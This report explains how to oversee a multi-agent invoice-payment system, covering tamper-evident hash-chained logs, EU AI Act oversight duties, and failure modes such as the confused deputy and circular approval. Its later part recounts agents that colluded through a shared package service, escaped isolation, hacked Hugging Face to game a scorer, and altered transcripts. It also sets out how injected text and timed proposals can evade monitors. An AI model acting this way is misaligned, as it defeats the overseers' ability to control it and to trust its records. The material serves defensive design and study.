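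If the invoice clerk tired in this way, they would refuse only about 4.7 of the 9 harmful payments among the 109 alarms a day from the company's original monitor. With a stricter monitor that raised 20 alarms, 6 of them real, the clerk would refuse all 6. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the company should find its own limit from the planted cases. Once the clerk reaches that limit, the remaining payments should go to a second clerk or wait until the next day. If the system approved them automatically, an attacker could get a harmful payment through by filling the queue.

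Some developers have their agents handle requests differently depending on the risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

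### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some companies to take these problems into account. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, providers of *high-risk* AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The high-risk legal category includes certain uses in areas such as employment and credit.

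Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

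The rule therefore covers advisory systems as well as those that act, but it doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch mistakes or a maximum number of cases per person. A company could give its staff a stop button and a training course and still have a clerk who approves nearly everything. Measurements from planted cases would be much better evidence that the oversight works.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments now in force have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems embedded in products, Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028. The invoice assistant is probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list paying suppliers' bills. The same adviser probably would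 be high-risk if the company used it to judge individual customers' creditworthiness.

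## Keeping a log that agents can write to but not read or alter

Suppose the clerk pays a forged invoice on the adviser's recommendation, and the company discovers the forgery three months later. To find out what went wrong, it needs to know what the reader put on the form, which rules the gate checked and what the adviser recommended. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes Saltzer and Schroeder's compromise-recording principle, under which a system that can't prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably. An ordinary log file does not meet that standard if a hijacked component can change it.

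### Write-only, append-only and tamper-evident

People often use these three terms interchangeably, but they describe different protections.

| Property | Meaning | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-only | Those who add entries cannot read any | Agents learning from the log or using it to communicate | Someone else may edit it |
| Append-only | Nobody can change or delete an entry | Covering up a past action | Agents may be able to read it |
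| Tamper-evident | A check reveals any change | Changes that nobody notices | The original entry may be gone |

Write-only and append-only are separate properties. A suggestion box is write-only for the people who post slips in it, but whoever has the key can throw a slip away. A group chat in which nobody can delete a message is append-only, but every member can read it. The invoice company wants its agents to be able to add entries to the log but not read, edit or delete them. It also wants the log to be tamper-evident for everybody else, including the administrators of the machine that stores it.

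A log that is append-only even for administrators is hard to build. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion takes hardware that can write but not erase, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose. Most software therefore aims to make tampering detectable, and relies on ordinary permissions and backups to protect the entries.

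### Why agents should not read the log

An agent that reads the log can learn what the company watches. The entries might show that the monitor flags a second bill from the same supplier only if it arrives within seven days of the first, or that proposals under 1,000 euros rarely reach the clerk. A hijacked proposer could then choose its timing and amounts to avoid an alarm.

Agents could also use the log to pass messages. Every component in the invoice system writes to it, so if every component could also read it, the log would connect all the parts that the company had separated. If the reader could copy a sentence from an email into the log and the proposer could read it there, the narrow fields on the form would not keep that sentence from the proposer.

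A log service can easily give agents read access by accident. If it answers each new entry with the entry's number in the sequence, an agent can tell how many entries the others have added since its last one, and two agents could use this to signal to each other. The service should reply only with whether it stored the entry. An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores the log may be able to open the file directly, so the log should be on a different machine.

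Components sometimes need to look up past events. The gate, for example, has to check whether the company has already paid an invoice. The company should keep that information in a separate list of payments with narrow fields, which is also faster to search than the log. Jing's gate looked up approvals in its log, and with 50,000 entries it took 164 milliseconds to find the newest one. Searching backwards from the end cut this to 0.8 milliseconds, but finding the oldest entry still took 228. If the invoice assistant writes four entries for each payment, the log will pass 50,000 entries on its second day.

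### Who writes an entry and what it contains

The most important entries should come from the gate and the payer, because an agent's account of its actions is only a claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. After somebody clicks "confirm" in the chat window of the firm's agent, the agent sends a document to a press address and logs the confirmation. But the separate server that issues approvals has none for that email. The agent's entry shows only that its own interface recorded a click under somebody's account.

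Agent software can also leave things out of its records without anyone intending it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the *harness*, the program that runs an agent and calls tools for it. SWE-agent, a popular harness for coding agents, saved records with missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. For example, when the model made several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a record that looked complete.

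In the invoice system, the reader, proposer and adviser can still add entries, but the log service labels each entry with the component that sent it. The service identifies the component by its login, never by the entry's text, because otherwise a hijacked reader could add an entry that appears to come from the gate.

The payer should write one entry before it sends a transfer and another once the bank has confirmed it. If the payer crashes in between, staff will see that the first entry has no match and can ask the bank what happened. The payer should not send money until the log service confirms that it has stored the first entry. A log outage will then stop payments, so the company may need a standby log server.

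A payer's entry for the 1,250 euro invoice might contain the following fields.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 18204, 14:02:11 |
| Writer | Payer |
| Case number, shared by every entry about this payment | P-7731 |
| Action and exact values | Pay supplier 4471, invoice 20931, 1,250.00 euros |
| Source of each value | Amount: supplier email; account number: supplier file |
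| Decision and reason | Allowed, within purchase order |
| Who approved it | Policy gate |
| Versions in force | Policy, reader model and reader prompt |
| Result | Awaiting the bank's confirmation |
| Link to the previous entry | A hash |

The log needs the exact values because "payment approved" doesn't show which payment the gate approved. Zhao found this gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose seven minimum log fields include the requested action but not details such as its recipient. The case number lets an auditor match entries that different components wrote about the same payment. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, also records a reason code for each decision and labels for where the information came from. The log needs the versions because the company may have replaced the reader's model by the time anyone investigates.

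### The hash chain

The link to the previous entry is what makes tampering evident. A *hash function* calculates a text's digest, also called its *hash*. In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry depends on that entry and on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash and *H* is the hash function. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on reliably dating documents.

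A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment amount and keeps the last three digits, starting from a hash of zero. The log contains payments of 1,250, 900 and 400 euros. The first entry's hash is 250. For the second entry, 7 × 250 + 900 = 2,650, so its hash is 650. Suppose a thief then changes the second payment from 900 to 90 euros.

| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Payment after tampering | Recalculated hash |
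|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 250 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 2 | 900 | 650 | 90 | 840 |
| 3 | 400 | 950 | 400 | 280 |

If the thief changes only the amount, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 840, while the log still has 650. If the thief also replaces 650 with 840, the third hash is wrong, because it should now be 280 and the log has 950. The thief therefore has to replace every later hash as well.

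The toy function is too weak for real use, because changing 900 to 1,900 would leave the second hash at 650 and nobody would notice. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 32-byte codes, and nobody has found a practical way to find two different texts with the same code.

Even with SHA-256, a thief with full control of the log can recalculate the whole chain. The tampered log would end in 280 and pass every internal check. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) also says that a chain alone reveals only local edits. The company therefore has to give the latest hash to somebody outside the thief's control, such as its external accountants. If they hold 950, a log that ends in 280 is evidence of tampering.

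They also need the number of entries. If the thief deletes the third entry, the remaining two still form a valid chain ending at 650. For this reason, *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, accepts both the latest hash and an entry count from outside.

The interval between these handovers determines how much a thief can rewrite. At 40,000 entries in an eight-hour day, an hourly handover leaves up to 5,000 recent entries exposed. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems hand over the hash after every privileged action, while a low-risk simulator can wait until the end of a mission. The invoice company could hand it over every few minutes and again just before the afternoon batch of payments is sent.

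The recipient must be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs the append-only log itself. Other options include a public timestamping service, which adds its own signature and the time, and cloud storage that locks files against changes for a set period.

### Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys

Schneier and Kelsey dealt with a harder case, in which the machine that keeps the log is often offline and an intruder may capture it. Their example is an electronic wallet that only occasionally contacts its bank. The wallet and the bank start with a shared secret key, *A*₀. The wallet uses the current key to authenticate each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one:

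*A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ).

A hash is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so an intruder who finds the current key cannot recover the earlier ones, and so cannot forge earlier entries. The bank knows *A*₀, so it can calculate every key and check the whole log the next time the wallet connects. It will also detect any missing entries then.

The wallet also encrypts each entry with a key derived from *A*ⱼ and the type of entry. This stops the intruder from reading the older entries and lets the bank give an auditor the keys to only some types of entry. The auditor can read those entries but cannot alter them undetected.

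None of this protects entries written after the intruder takes over, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. Schneier and Kelsey also say that the method is unnecessary if the untrusted machine always has a reliable connection to a trusted one, since it can send each entry there at once. The invoice company has such a connection, so it should send entries straight to a separate log server and use the hash chain mainly to protect against people who control that server.

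### Hash trees and Certificate Transparency

A hash chain is slow to check when the log is large. To prove that one entry belongs to the log, the company has to supply all the hashes that come after it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that a chain might need 800 MB of data to do this for a random entry among 80 million. The paper's own design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 KB.

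Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses essentially the same tree. Anyone can search the logs for certificates issued in error. As Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single *root hash* remains. Any change to an entry changes the root hash.

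To check the fourth entry in a log of seven, an auditor who has the root hash needs three more hashes from the log: one for the third entry, one for the first two together, and one for the last three together. The auditor hashes the fourth entry and combines the result with the three hashes in turn. If the final value matches the root hash, the entry is in the log.

A tree of *n* entries has about log₂ *n* levels, and the proof needs at most one hash per level. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Doubling the log to two million entries adds one hash.

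An auditor can also use the tree to check that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root hash when the log had four entries, and it now has seven. The log supplies the combined hash of the three new entries. If hashing the old root with this hash gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. The proof takes a few more hashes when the old log's size is not a power of two, but never more than 21 for a log of a million entries.

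A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues warn that Certificate Transparency's own checks do not rule this out, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the root hashes they receive, or that the operator make each one public.

The invoice company probably doesn't need a tree for its own checks, because an ordinary computer can recalculate a chain of a million entries in seconds. A tree would help if suppliers or customers wanted proof that a particular entry was in the log. The company could show a supplier the entry for that supplier's payment and 20 hashes, without revealing what it pays anybody else.

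### What a valid chain cannot prove

A hash chain protects records as they were written, even if they are false or incomplete. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a coding harness write false records with a hash chain over them. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 more it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees only the integrity of events that reach the recorder.

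Zhao proves that a better seal on the log cannot reveal actions the agent left out. Two versions of the same month show why. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so no check of the log alone can establish that every email had approval. The proof assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent records are accurate.

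Disproving a claim is much easier than proving it. One unapproved email disproves the firm's statement, provided the record of approvals is complete. If a failed storage migration has destroyed an hour of approvals, an auditor who finds no approval from that hour can't conclude that nobody gave one. Zhao recommends reporting such a case as undecidable and naming the missing record.

The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write. An auditor compares the two, checking each for entries missing from the other. The invoice company's bank statement is already a very good second record. If a transfer on the statement has no matching log entry, the log is missing a payment. If a log entry has no matching transfer, either the payment failed or the entry is false. For emails, the auditor can use the mail server's own record in the same way.

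Dai and colleagues tested a more general version for software agents. They recorded, from outside the harness, every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They used fixed rules to compare this record with the harness's own. On 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations. It found no invented text in the 84 unaltered records, but it did find real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them.

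In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions the researchers had defined in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms had the same cause, and another exception eliminated them. An attacker who knew the rules also found that the comparison accepted genuine sentences copied to another place in the record. A stricter rule that let each sentence count only once fixed this.

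If a component writes a false entry and every other record repeats the mistake, comparing the records will not reveal it. For example, if the reader misreads 1.250,00 as 125000, the log will preserve 125000. An auditor has to check the invoice to find the mistake, so the company should keep the original email for as long as it keeps the entry.

### Jing's lost entries

Entries can also disappear by accident. In Jing's main benchmark, where actions ran one at a time, the log recorded every step. When several processes wrote to it at once, some entries overwrote each other.

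| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The test also left 12 damaged lines. Jing's software skipped damaged lines without warning when it read the log, so nobody would have known that the log was incomplete. The fix was to let only one process write at a time and to wait until each entry was on the disk. Losses then fell to zero with up to eight writers, in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

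Six components of the invoice system write to the log. At the rate for two writers, the system would lose nearly 3,900 of its 40,000 daily entries. Its real losses would probably be lower, because Jing's processes were competing to write and the company's entries would arrive further apart. But even a 1% loss would mean 400 entries a day, and an attacker could increase the losses by flooding the log.

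Chaining wouldn't reveal the loss of an entry that disappeared before it joined the chain. Two writers could also link their entries to the same previous hash, which would split the chain. The company should therefore have a single log service that accepts entries from all the components and puts them in order. Each component can also number its own entries. If the gate's entry 511 is followed by its entry 513, entry 512 is missing. A separate program should count gaps and damaged lines every day and alert the company's staff to any it finds.

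### Who reads the log

Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. If a dishonest operator can predict which entries an auditor will skip, those entries are not protected either. The invoice company should check the chain, the entry counts and the bank statement with ordinary code every day, and have a person examine a random sample of cases.

A company with 40,000 log entries a day may want a language model to read them too. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that models can explain a record well but are poor at judging whether it is true. Three models read records of coding runs and correctly named the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of them. The researchers then changed one item in each of 115 records and asked whether anyone had altered them.

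| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had refined these alterations until another model could not spot them even with the original for comparison, so cruder tampering might be easier to notice. The models also overestimated the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

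Whether the models flagged invented text depended on the question. When Dai and colleagues asked only what had happened in the 14 runs with an invented sentence, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time, but it flagged all 14 when they asked whether the record was faithful. A company that uses a model to audit its log should therefore ask it directly whether each entry has independent support.

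In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a passed one before the model saw the result. The false result also appeared in the outside record of the model's messages, where it misled a model examining the run. The separate record of programs still contained the test's failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs in which the software test had failed.

Dai and colleagues did not test prompt injection, but an injected prompt could take the same route. A supplier could write in an email that an auditor has already cleared its account, and the agent that reads the email could copy the sentence into a log entry. A model that audits the log would then read the attacker's text. The company should treat everything that agents write to the log as untrusted, give the auditing model only the fixed fields, and restrict its output as tightly as the monitor's alarms.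 A separate model with no tools can check the free text if needed.

### Personal data in the log

Logs also attract attackers because they hold information from the whole system. The invoice log may contain the names and bank details of self-employed suppliers, as well as a record of each decision the clerk made. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by role and keeping only the evidence an investigation would need. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every entry by default and can reveal one event without revealing the others.

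A log that nobody may otherwise change can still allow the deletion of personal data. The hash chain in *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, covers the decision and a hash of the contents, but not the encrypted contents themselves. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted contents and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its check, and the outcome of each decision remains.

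The leftover hash can reveal information. If the contents are just an account number, someone could hash every possible number until one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the contents before hashing them, and erasing that value together with the contents.

### Rules on logs

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers logs in control AU-9, "Protection of Audit Information". According to Jing, this includes protecting them from unauthorised changes and deletion. For the invoice company, that means no component can have permission to edit the log, and administrators who run the payment system should not also control the log server.

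Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. According to Zhao, Article 12 and the oversight duties in Article 14 both apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

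Zhao criticizes Article 12 for requiring records without specifying which ones would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may fill some of the gap, but in late September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was still a final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. A company could satisfy the article with a log written entirely by its own agent software. That kind of log passed its check in all 28 of Dai and colleagues' falsified runs.

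## How systems of separated agents fail

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and the internet, and no outsider had hijacked them. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examines what the agents did. The invoice company's components have much narrower jobs, but the same kinds of weakness could cost the company money even if every component stays within its permissions.

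### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose the company adds two agents. The contact agent updates a supplier's email address when the supplier asks. The records agent emails a change-of-account form to the address on file. When the form comes back, a member of staff types the new account number into the supplier file. A thief posing as supplier 4471 gives the contact agent a new email address. A week later he asks for the form, receives it at that address and returns it with his own account number. The supplier's next payment, 1,250 euros, goes to him. Neither agent exceeded its permissions, and the payer took the account number from the supplier file, as it should.

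Phones have long had a similar problem. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two colluding Android apps can leak a user's email credentials, even though only one can read the credentials and only the other has internet access.

The log of the invoice fraud would contain only permitted actions. The warning sign is that a new email address is followed by a new account number and then a payment. Somebody has to know that this combination is dangerous to look for it, and reviewing permissions one at a time won't reveal the danger.

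### Least autonomy

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find dangerous combinations before a system runs. Under least privilege, a designer limits what an agent can access directly. Under *least autonomy*, the designer also counts everything the agent could get other agents to do. (Least agency, the similar-sounding OWASP rule, limits the decisions that one agent may make.)

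In the Hugging Face incident, a list of one agent's permissions would have revealed almost none of its influence. The agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents' records and found that 9 of those agents had received work that started with this one.

Parisel's method begins by measuring how far apart two resources are in the organisation:

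*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1).

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the records. The distance between a resource and itself is zero. With *F* at 1.75, which Parisel uses for sensitive records, the distances are as follows.

| Smallest unit that contains both resources | *D* | Distance |
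|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 0 | 0.875 |
| One division | 1 | 0.219 |
| One department | 2 | 0.055 |
| One team | 3 | 0.014 |

Each additional level of the organisation that two resources share divides the distance between them by four. Sensitivity can at most double that distance, so its effect is always smaller than that of one shared level.

The designer then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, and if the greatest distance between anything the first writes and anything the second reads reaches the company's chosen threshold. Two agents that can message each other directly may get arrows in both directions, because an agent that only receives tasks can still send back a result with a hidden instruction. An agent's reach is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can get to by following the arrows.

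A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's reach includes two actions that are further apart than a fixed budget.
- Somebody has explicitly authorised every arrow.
- No agent can approve another's access if either can influence the other, and no chain of influence joins two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

Parisel works through an example of an invented company with ten agents, a threshold of 0.219 and a budget of 0.5. In two of the pairs, every agent's reach spans only 0.219, so each agent passes on its own. But in one pair the approver can influence the agent whose access it approves, and in the other the agent asking for access can influence its approver. The third condition catches both pairs.

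This example is the only test of the method so far, and the invoice company would have to adapt it carefully. Supplier emails and the bank account might both belong to the accounts team, which would put them at a distance of 0.014. A single agent could then read the emails and make the payments while staying well within the budget, even though the company divided the work to prevent this. The company would have to place the mailbox and the bank account on distant branches, even if its organisation chart groups them together.

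The method also ignores the order and timing of actions, and it does not measure the risk of financial loss. It can raise false alarms too, because an approver normally has to pass its decision to the agent waiting for it, and the third condition may treat this as dangerous influence. The method is probably most useful for listing connections that a person should then examine.

### Tracking permissions across a session

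The gate can also track what has already happened during a session. Tallam points out that existing policy engines, the programs that decide whether to allow a request, evaluate each request separately. An agent may have permission to read a confidential contract and to send emails. A gate that tracks the session can allow either action on its own but block the email once the agent has read the contract.

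Tallam's design can also evaluate a whole plan before the agent starts. Besides allowing or refusing an action, it can pause the agent, refer the case to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action's details, wait for a condition or reverse a completed action. The core of the engine made its decisions in less than 10 microseconds, but Tallam has not tested the full design with working agents.

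Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which records how information moves among agents, tools and databases. It compares each path with a set of rules and keeps following it when one agent hands work to another or the user starts a new round of conversation. In the designers' own tests, no attack succeeded, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. However, the designers assumed that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had received no hostile input from outside.

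Tracking a single session is not enough to catch the change-of-account fraud, because the thief waited a week and dealt with two different agents. The company has to attach the history to the supplier instead of the conversation. A rule could then hold any new account number for 30 days after a change of email address, unless a member of staff has phoned the supplier on its old number. An honest supplier that changed both would have to take a phone call, which seems a minor inconvenience.

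### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a component induced to use its authority by another component that lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. Tallam explains that the deputy fails to distinguish its own authority to act from the caller's right to choose what it acts on. For example, a phone app without permission to see the user's location might get the location through the settings app, which has permission.

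Suppose the invoice company adds an enquiry agent that answers suppliers' questions about payment dates. It cannot read purchase orders, but it can send questions to the proposer, which can read them. A competitor of supplier 4471 emails to ask what the company pays 4471 for steel brackets. The enquiry agent passes the question to the proposer. Because the request came from inside the company, the proposer looks up the order and answers. The enquiry agent then emails the price to the competitor.

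A person reading the log would see the proposer open a purchase order, which it does thousands of times a day. They could detect the fraud only if the entry also identified the original request, which would show that the supplier who asked is not the supplier on the order. Every request between components should therefore carry the case number and the identity of whoever started it.

Tallam's remedy is to make authority shrink each time one party acts for another. If a request passes through *n* parties, and *A*ᵢ is the set of unexpired permissions that party *i* holds, the last party may use only

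*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ,

which means the permissions that all of them hold. The enquiry agent can read payment dates and the proposer can read purchase orders. They have no permission in common that covers prices, so the system refuses the question.

The company can't apply this rule throughout the invoice system. The reader has no access to the bank, so a payer acting on the reader's behalf would have none either and couldn't pay any invoices. The payer has to act on the gate's approval, which the gate bases on its own check of the purchase order. Shrinking authority therefore suits cases where one agent asks another for help. When untrusted text can lead to a sensitive action, the system needs a typed proposal and a fresh decision on whether to approve it.

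Training a model to resist hostile instructions is not enough to stop people from using an agent to do things they are not permitted to do themselves. Ji and colleagues simulated a smart home in which a guest was allowed only to leave messages, while the agent could also open the front door for the owner. The agent's model had been specially trained against prompt injection, but the researchers still found it feasible for the guest to get the door opened.

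### Circular approval

Suppose the company replaces its proposer with two, one for goods and one for services. To save the clerk's time, each is allowed to approve the other's small exceptions, such as invoices under 200 euros that have no purchase order. If both have the goal of clearing overdue invoices, each will probably approve nearly everything the other sends, even though every payment appears to satisfy separation of duties because no agent approves its own proposal. At 150 exceptions a day averaging 100 euros each, about 15,000 euros would go out every day without an independent check.

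This can happen without the two agents conspiring, since they may share a goal or run on the same model and make correlated errors. An approval also loses its value if the agent asking for it writes the evidence that the approver reads. In one of Parisel's flagged pairs, the requesting agent could write to the evidence queue that the other agent used to make its decision.

Something similar happened during the Hugging Face incident, when one agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as harmless. A model that later helped analyse the incident suggested that an earlier account may have overstated how worrying this was, partly because other agents had approved the change. Those agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code, so their approval should not have counted. Circular approval can therefore let the original action through and also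 mislead a later reviewer.

To find such loops, the company can draw an arrow from each approver to the agents whose requests it approves. If a path of arrows leads back to the agent where it started, the approval is circular, however many agents it includes. Ordinary code can run this check whenever an approval rule changes. In the log, the sign of a loop is a pair of agents that almost never refuse each other's requests, although other approvers regularly refuse similar ones.

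The remedy is to make approvals run in one direction and end with ordinary code or a person. The approver should also get its evidence from a source the requester cannot change. The company's policy gate meets both requirements because it makes no proposals and reads the purchase order directly.

### Missing context

Each component of the invoice system sees only part of a case. Suppose a forged invoice arrives from an email address that the supplier has never used. The reader sees the new address, the proposer sees that the purchase order was opened only yesterday, the delivery check finds no warehouse record of a delivery, and the gate reads the supplier's account number, which changed last week. The monitor, which reads only forms, proposals and approvals, sees none of these signs.

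If each sign also appears on 5% of honest invoices, a component that checks for one sign and raises an alarm whenever it appears would produce about 500 false alarms a day. If the signs are independent, about five honest invoices a day will have at least three of them, and one will have all four only about once every 16 days. The true numbers would be higher because real signs tend to occur together. For example, a supplier that has just moved may have both a new address and a new bank.

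The company could have each component add a yes-or-no flag to the case, and use ordinary code to count the flags and send any case with three or more to the clerk. No component would have to see another's documents, whereas letting one agent read everything would undo much of the division. Code should set the flags wherever it can, because a hijacked reader could leave out its flag.

People can also lack context when warnings go to different teams. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. Even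 then, incident-response leaders did not realise that the agents had been communicating on a significant scale.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not match credentials from its investigation with those stolen from Hugging Face until 20 July. In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Those signals would have been easier to connect if one person had been responsible for a single case file containing every warning about the agents.

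### Shared parts

Two components that look separate on a diagram may depend on the same model, computer or service. A fault in the shared part can then affect both, and the components may be able to communicate through it. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted users to share as little machinery as possible.

Suppose all the invoice components run on one server and keep working files in the same temporary folder. A hijacked reader could save the full text of an email there for the proposer to open, much as it could use the log if agents were able to read it. The permission table would not show this route, because it lists the company's records but not the server's folders.

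The company should therefore list everything that components share, including folders, login credentials and software services, and give each item its own column in the table. Any shared item that one component can write to and another can read is a possible channel between them. The reader and the payer should run on different machines under different accounts. If components must share something, such as a store of approved software, they should be able to read it but not write to it.

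The Hugging Face incident began with a channel that let separated agents communicate. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, with tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. All of them could install software through one internal package service. According to Wijk and colleagues, the service was not designed to keep different users' activity apart. The permissions that agents needed to install packages also let them leave messages for each other.

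Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from this group. The agents were looking for a way to get a passing score without solving the task. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for the tasks' solutions.

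Agents had used the package service in this way before. In May, agents in training had left notes for each other there using a login credential that OpenAI had given to all of them, so they did not need to exploit a vulnerability. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and restricted what agents could request from the service. Two days later, agents found another way to leave messages in it. They then reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability.

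Wijk and colleagues also estimate that agents had made small changes to roughly 7% of the transcripts. This is a good reason to keep tamper-evident logs outside the agents' control.

### The limits of METR's investigation

The investigation covers only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested the investigation and chose the dates it covered. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The earlier episodes in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of OpenAI's response were outside the investigation's scope.

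The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke with nine of its researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the published report, though the investigators state that they disclosed any important removals. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting decisions.

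The records have gaps. Wijk and colleagues believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of the service to edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that such edits or deletions changed the record much, but they cannot rule it out.

The most serious limitation is that there was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra does not believe the model deceived the investigators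 but cannot confirm this.

These problems affect the details of who persuaded whom, and why, more than they affect the main finding. OpenAI's investigation, though it drew partly on METR's work, also found that the agents used the package service to communicate and reach the internet.

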